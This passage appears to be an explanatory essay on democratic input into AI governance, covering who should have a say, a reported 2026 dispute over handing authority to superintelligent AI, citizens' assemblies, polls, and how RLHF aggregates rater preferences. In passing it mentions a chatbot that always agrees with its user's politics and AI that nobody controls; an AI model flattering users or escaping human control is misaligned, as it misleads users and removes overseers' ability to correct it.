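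Goodin's difficulty about who is affected is extreme in the case of future people. Billions of them will have depended on the decision if humanity survives, but if it doesn't, they will never exist, and on a person-affecting view nobody will have been left out. Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that present people cannot affect those who live several generations later, so the all-affected principle doesn't require anyone to consult them. This would solve the problem, but it is hard to accept for a decision that could determine whether there are any later generations.

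The same disputes arise about beings that aren't human. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AI systems from voting simply because they are AI. They argue that to qualify, an AI would have to be able to act for itself and have interests of its own, but they are unsure whether any AI will ever meet these conditions.

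### Why a vote is not a right

Suppose all these problems were solved and everyone on Earth had a fair vote. The majority could still decide to sacrifice the minority.

Nozick made this point with a story about a slave whose master is brutal at first. The master becomes kinder, lets his slaves keep some of their earnings, and eventually lets his other 10,000 slaves decide by vote what all of them must do. They later let this slave join their discussions, then vote to break ties, and finally vote every time. Nozick asks at which stage he stopped being a slave. At the final stage, which many readers will call democracy, his vote will almost never change what the others make him do.

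Stilz gives the example of the Navajo people, who can vote in American elections but may not have enough votes to defend their interests there, so they need rights that don't depend on winning. A foreign resident of a decent democracy is in the opposite position, because the courts protect her from assault but she can't vote on her taxes. Both lack something important that more elections for the Navajo or more police for the foreign resident would not provide.

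Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that if voters controlled a single all-powerful AI, they could use it to make everyone live as the majority wanted. He would rather give everyone a personal AI, improved in small steps so that no new version could defeat all the earlier ones combined. He gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of preventing the leading developer from keeping the best system for itself, and would much prefer a pause. He also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build superintelligence. These views are compatible, since a person can want a vote on whether to create a dangerous power and also want limits on what any majority may do with it.

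### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026 a dispute broke out over whether humans should keep the final say. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions. The employees reason as people do about self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths once machines are demonstrably safer. Mills also cited a company slide from several years earlier, made public by a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

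Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will; Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compares rule by AI to autocracy and says that greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination in either case. He distinguishes governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and favours automating many tasks.

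Both accounts could be true, since Mills was describing some employees and Amodei was speaking for himself. Her sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the company can tell how many employees hold the view. Amodei's earlier remarks, which she also quotes, are mixed. In February he said people would want to hand decisions to AI when lives or safety were at stake, which is consistent with his denial if he meant tasks like driving. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with his denial. In it he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented this as one possible economy among others, and said the AI's choices could be derived from human values.

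People outside Anthropic also hold this view. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, who despises the view himself, said people share it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

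Whether ceding control to AI would be wrong depends partly on why people should have a say. If a say matters only because it leads to better decisions, there would be little reason to keep it under an AI that governed better than any parliament and respected everyone's rights. Amodei's comparison with autocracy requires the stronger claim that people should govern themselves even when someone else would do it better. That claim is plausible, but it also makes it harder to justify AI companies making decisions for the public, as they do now.

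Lovely argues that a democratic process for AI would begin by asking whether to build a machine designed to replace human labour, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, but they could only suggest how the model should behave, not whether it should exist. Amodei has said he would accept some kind of joint oversight by several democratic governments, because a single government could abuse the technology just as a company could, but that this would take years. Lovely replies that, by Amodei's own estimate, "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as next year.

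Lovely's criticism of the timing is strong, but he goes too far in asserting that no public would ever vote to build such AI, since nobody has held the vote. People never voted on whether to invent the railway or the computer either. The better reason for treating AI differently is that Amodei himself believes it could cause human extinction.

### Proposals for giving the public a say

The best-known demand for public approval is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. The public could therefore reject the technology even if scientists judged it safe. More than 50,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political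 strategist Steve Bannon. The range of signatories shows that the demand is not partisan, but they are no more representative of the public than AI company employees are.

The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also reported a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow from the 5% figure, because someone could want a few regulations and still want America to win the race. The 64% figure is better evidence for his side.

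*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a more definite institution. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of AI companies and national governments, would set the pace of the most advanced AI. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale who studies citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, deliberate about public questions.

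They argue that companies and governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that the others will. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two AI companies, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same.

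On this account, the companies need reassurance more than force. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Landemore and Tang think this access could help with verification. But they think a rival company or government won't be reassured by evaluators whom the companies engage and who use the companies' definitions of danger. They look to the assembly as a witness that all sides could believe.

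The argument depends on everyone preferring the stag. If racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 6, a company would do better to race, however much it trusted its rival, and no witness could change that. President Trump seems to see the competition with China this way. When he rejected a slowdown in September, he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang could reply that he is mistaken about the prize, since an AI that nobody controls benefits no country, but the assembly would first have to persuade him of the danger.

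An assembly also gives most people only a chance of a say. If it had 1,000 members chosen by lot from the whole world, each person's chance of selection would be about 1 in 8 million. Its members could study the question properly, which referendum voters rarely have time to do, but everyone else would have to trust strangers they could not vote out. This may be acceptable if the assembly advises governments, but it is harder to accept if the assembly's decision is final.

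Mushkani and colleagues would spread participation more widely. Their "right to AI" is a right to help govern the systems that shape people's lives, and is modelled on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city". Besides the public's role in producing data, they appeal to democratic legitimacy, to fairness towards minorities whose values large datasets may miss, and to people's ability to form their own views when AI filters what they read. They describe four levels of participation, in which people are:

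1. consumers who at most fill in a survey
2. users whose feedback a company takes into account
3. citizens whose government regulates AI
4. members of bodies that control AI directly, such as local data trusts and citizens' assemblies

This suits an AI system that allocates housing in Montreal, where tenants may notice problems that engineers have missed. It suits superintelligence less well, because a local council can refuse to use a dangerous system but can't protect its residents from one built elsewhere. Ranking direct control above elected government is also questionable, since the people with time to attend meetings may be less representative than the people who vote.

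### The case for companies, markets and existing governments

Many people would leave decisions about AI with those who make them now. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A market can also serve minorities better than a vote. If 60% of people want a cautious chatbot and 40% want a blunt one, companies can sell both, whereas a referendum would impose the cautious one on everybody. Stilz adds that churches, universities and companies often govern themselves legitimately without being democracies.

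Existing governments have advantages too. They already have courts, elections and the power to enforce their decisions, which a global assembly would have to borrow. They can also act before the world agrees on who should vote.

The argument for markets is convincing for ordinary products, including most of what people now do with AI. It fails for a danger that everyone shares, because nobody can buy a world without superintelligence. Competition also rewards the company that takes more risk. Altman and Brockman acknowledge this, and want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say that society must decide what those limits should be. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies obeyed or what would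 happen to one that didn't.

Governments have a better claim than companies to decide for their own citizens. Americans elect their president, even one who refuses to slow down. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, the writer Mackenzie Austin (2026) observes that nobody elected Altman, who had said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. But an American election gives no authority over the farmer in Kenya. International agreements are probably the most realistic way to take account of him, and governments know how to make them.

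### What people want

Americans have told pollsters fairly consistently that AI is moving too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
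| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop AI development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI, keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
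| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. CBS and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about a week apart, but 55% wanted to stop or slow down AI in the CBS poll and 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. The margins of error, 2.5 and 3.5 points, don't explain the gap. Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety and described a temporary delay, which probably made it easier to support. Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but a majority of Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast in the three polls that asked about speed and published results by party. However, only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted to stop or slow it down.

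These polls are good evidence that most Americans would like more caution. They are weaker evidence for a ban, which only 12% chose when CBS offered it without conditions. None of the five questions was about who should decide, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction. The polls also leave out the 96% of the world's people who aren't American.

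US voters could act on their opinions in the November 2026 elections. According to a Washington Post report that Hendrix cites, Democrats had attacked the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation. They won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

But a congressional election covers many issues at once, so the result can't show what voters wanted done about AI. Someone who wanted to ban superintelligence and someone who only wanted a lower electricity bill could easily have voted for the same Democrat. This was not the election Häggström wanted, in which well-informed voters would choose after a campaign about the risks of AI.

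## How many people's judgements are combined, and who is outvoted

Even if everyone agreed on who should have a say over how an AI behaves, they would still disagree about how it should behave, and some rule would have to combine their judgements into one decision. AI companies already apply such a rule whenever they train a chatbot on people's preferences, and it can produce a different result from a majority vote.

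### How preference training counts votes

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It works in three steps:

1. People known as raters see a question and two possible answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. The company trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

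The reward model usually turns scores into predictions with this formula:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. The formula treats the raters as one person who sometimes chooses inconsistently, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. If 60 out of 100 raters choose A, the reward model learns the same scores whether all 100 were slightly unsure or two groups firmly disagreed.

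Raters differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, such as their income or politics. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the training then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which, with three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), includes a short proof that the best-fitting reward model gives its top score to the answer that wins most often on average, which is also the answer with the most Borda points. If the model predicts that an answer wins less often than it does, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must therefore equal its actual one. Since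 a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answer with the highest actual average gets the top score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score every answer independently, so real training only approximates the rule.

### The same votes with different winners

Suppose 60 people rank answer A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
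|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 60 to 40 | A |
| Borda count | B gets 140 points, A 120 and C 40 | B |
| Protect the worst-off person | Someone ranks A last and someone ranks C last, but nobody ranks B last | B |

Majority rule picks A, which 40 people rank last. The Borda count picks B, which everyone ranks first or second. If raters compared each pair equally often, a reward model fitted to their choices would predict that they prefer B to A 58% of the time, although only 40% do. This is because the model gives each answer a single score for all comparisons, so B's unanimous wins over C also raise its predicted chance of beating A.

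The rankings alone can't show that B does the most good, though it looks like the fairer choice. Suppose everyone gets 10 units of welfare from their favourite answer and none from their least favourite. B then produces 940 units in total if a second choice is worth 9, but only 460 if it is worth 1, while A produces 600 in both cases. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but raters don't reveal their utilities when they only pick the better of two answers.

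The Borda result is also easy to change. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40. If someone instead adds a slightly worse paraphrase of A, which everyone ranks just below A, there are four options and a first choice earns 3 points. A then beats B by 220 points to 180, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for chatbots, because the models that generate the candidate answers often produce many versions of the same one. With the original three options, the 60 could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would give A 120 points, C 100 and B 80.

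Even cleaning the data can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before they train the reward model. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, so it comes first. An engineer might make this choice to remove noise without realising that it determines whether 40 people get their last choice.

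With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, and it can fail people who have a lot at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose 80 users gain 1 unit each from the shorter answer and 20 lose 50 units each. Total welfare falls by 920 units, and each loser's complaint is 50 times as strong as any winner's. A utilitarian and a contractualist would both object to the shorter answer, but it wins by 80 votes to 20 if everyone picks the answer they prefer.

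Giving strong preferences more weight would help these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem is about rules that can take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one consistent ranking for the group. He set three further conditions:

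- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No rule can meet all the conditions. The Borda count breaks the second condition, since removing C reverses the group's ranking of A and B. Majority rule fails because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one rater ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

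The theorem still allows fair collective decisions in some cases. Majority rule meets all the conditions when there are only two options. It also works if an odd number of people disagree along a single scale, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem applies only to rules based on rankings alone. If people's gains and losses can be measured on a common scale, adding them up gives a consistent ranking that treats everyone equally and never overrides a unanimous preference.

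According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), combining diverse preferences into one score is "theoretically impossible to do without imposing value choices". This is right, because somebody has to choose the rule for combining them. But training a chatbot on whatever data is convenient also imposes a value choice, and so does refusing to combine preferences.

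Developers can also deal with circular preferences by letting the chatbot vary its answers. In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. With the three raters above, the chatbot would give each answer a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues compared this method with RLHF by asking how far each could fall short of the best possible average welfare. They assumed that people choose more reliably when the difference between two answers matters more to them. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a better worst case than Nash learning. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad, and it can be exponentially worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its original behaviour. These worst cases don't show that RLHF usually does badly. A better guarantee for average welfare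 doesn't protect the minority. With the 100 people in the table, Nash learning would always give answer A.

### Early experiments with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried another way of combining judgements about AI. They asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

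A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. For example, the larger group might contain 70% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has the support of about 79% of all participants but scores only 0.38. The organisers kept statements that scored above about 0.72.

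They trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and maths. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its rules, and they let the model decide what to do when rules conflicted.

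*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the smaller group could block a statement that most people supported, though it could not get a rule adopted that the larger group disliked. A small minority spread across both groups, such as members of a small religion, could do neither.

Google DeepMind tested Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. Some positions in the game were much better than others. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the worst-off players or maximise the total harvest,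 and only some knew their own position when they chose.

In the study of 890 people, not knowing their own position made the odds of choosing to help the worst off 2.6 times as high, enough to turn an even split into 72 to 28. When a new position meant that this principle no longer helped them, 66% of those who had chosen it without knowing their position chose it again, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

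The effect appeared in four of the five studies. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear effect. The word "disadvantaged" in the original description may have caused part of the effect, though the fifth study had only 235 participants and could have missed a real effect. Not knowing their positions didn't make all the participants agree, so a group would still need a way to settle disagreements.

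A third experiment changed the options instead of the voting rule. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. The participants ranked those drafts, criticised the winner and received a revised version.

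Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous about which side to take rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not increase in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. An analysis of the texts found that its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. People can feel that a statement represents them fairly and still lose the vote on what to do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that designers could change the voting rule inside the machine to give minorities more influence. The published version of the machine used the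 Schulze method, which would pick A in the example of 100 people. The machine's advantage is that it might draft a fourth answer that all 100 prefer to A.

### Protecting minorities since 2025

Some newer research tries to make the raters more representative. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery to pick 145 raters who matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained some small models on this panel's preferences and others on all the raters' preferences, and judged the models' answers by 75 rules from Anthropic's 2023 experiment. The panel's models did better under all six methods of combining the results, by a wider margin for bigger models. Choosing raters this way corrects for groups that are missing or over-represented. But a group that makes up 5% of Americans would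 have about seven people on the panel, and the others could still outvote them.

Other researchers train a model to improve results for whichever group it serves worst. Learning what a very small group wants can be difficult. In a test reported in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), shrinking the minority from 20% of the data to 1% lowered its satisfaction by 12% under an earlier version of this method and by 5.5% under a new version, which also learns from what the groups have in common. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that training a separate reward model for each kind of preference also narrowed the gap between groups.

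These methods can protect only the groups that researchers or their software have identified. Like the maximin rule, they also risk letting a small group with a trivial complaint hold back everyone else. Limited aggregation would handle this better, but a developer would need to know how much each complaint matters to the people who make it. Research that Halpern and colleagues review suggests that this may not require much more data. With one comparison per rater, a developer cannot tell an indifferent population from a bitterly split one. Under some assumptions, two per rater are enough to work out which kinds of preferences people have and how common each kind is.

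### Whether companies have to follow the result

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to following what the public said in these exercises. Anthropic trained its public model as an experiment, and later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic employees, including Joe Carlsmith, wrote the current constitution. Carlsmith discusses the work in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

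OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

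OpenAI had a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically. Participants ranked the answers to one question at a time, so they had little cause to consider what would happen if millions of people used the chatbot for political persuasion. But the company alone decided when such a reason was strong enough to override the rankings. It could have committed in advance to accept the result unless an outside body agreed that a change was unsafe.

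Public input has also had little effect on the voting rule used in training. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers have not yet applied the newer methods from voting theory to any widely available model. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in ways to collect public feedback, but collecting more feedback doesn't settle how to combine it.

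### Letting each user choose

Nobody has to be outvoted if each user can set how the chatbot behaves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* makes a strong case for this by pointing out that people can be in the minority on several things at once. Suppose 60% of users want formal language, 60% want detailed answers and 60% want a warm tone, and these preferences are unrelated. A chatbot that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of users, and about 6% get none of what they want.

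This solution works when A, B and C are styles of writing, but it fails when one person's choice affects others. A landlord might set his AI to reject applicants with foreign names, and the applicants can't change his settings. A campaigner might want help writing thousands of fake letters from voters. Someone who wants a chatbot with no restrictions on biology may just be curious, but the same setting would help a person trying to start an epidemic.

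Mill's *On Liberty* suggests a compromise in which people choose for themselves wherever their choices don't harm others, and society sets limits on the rest. But people disagree about what harms others. OpenAI notes that participants judged sexual content, which can look like a private matter, without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent. Similarly, a chatbot that always agrees with its user's politics may please that user and make the country harder to govern. The limits therefore have to be the same for everyone, and some people will be outvoted about where they lie.

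Companies also decide which settings exist. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, recalls realising that she could choose which stories to read online without knowing why they had appeared. Similarly, someone who can choose among a chatbot's five personalities has no say over the rules that all five share.
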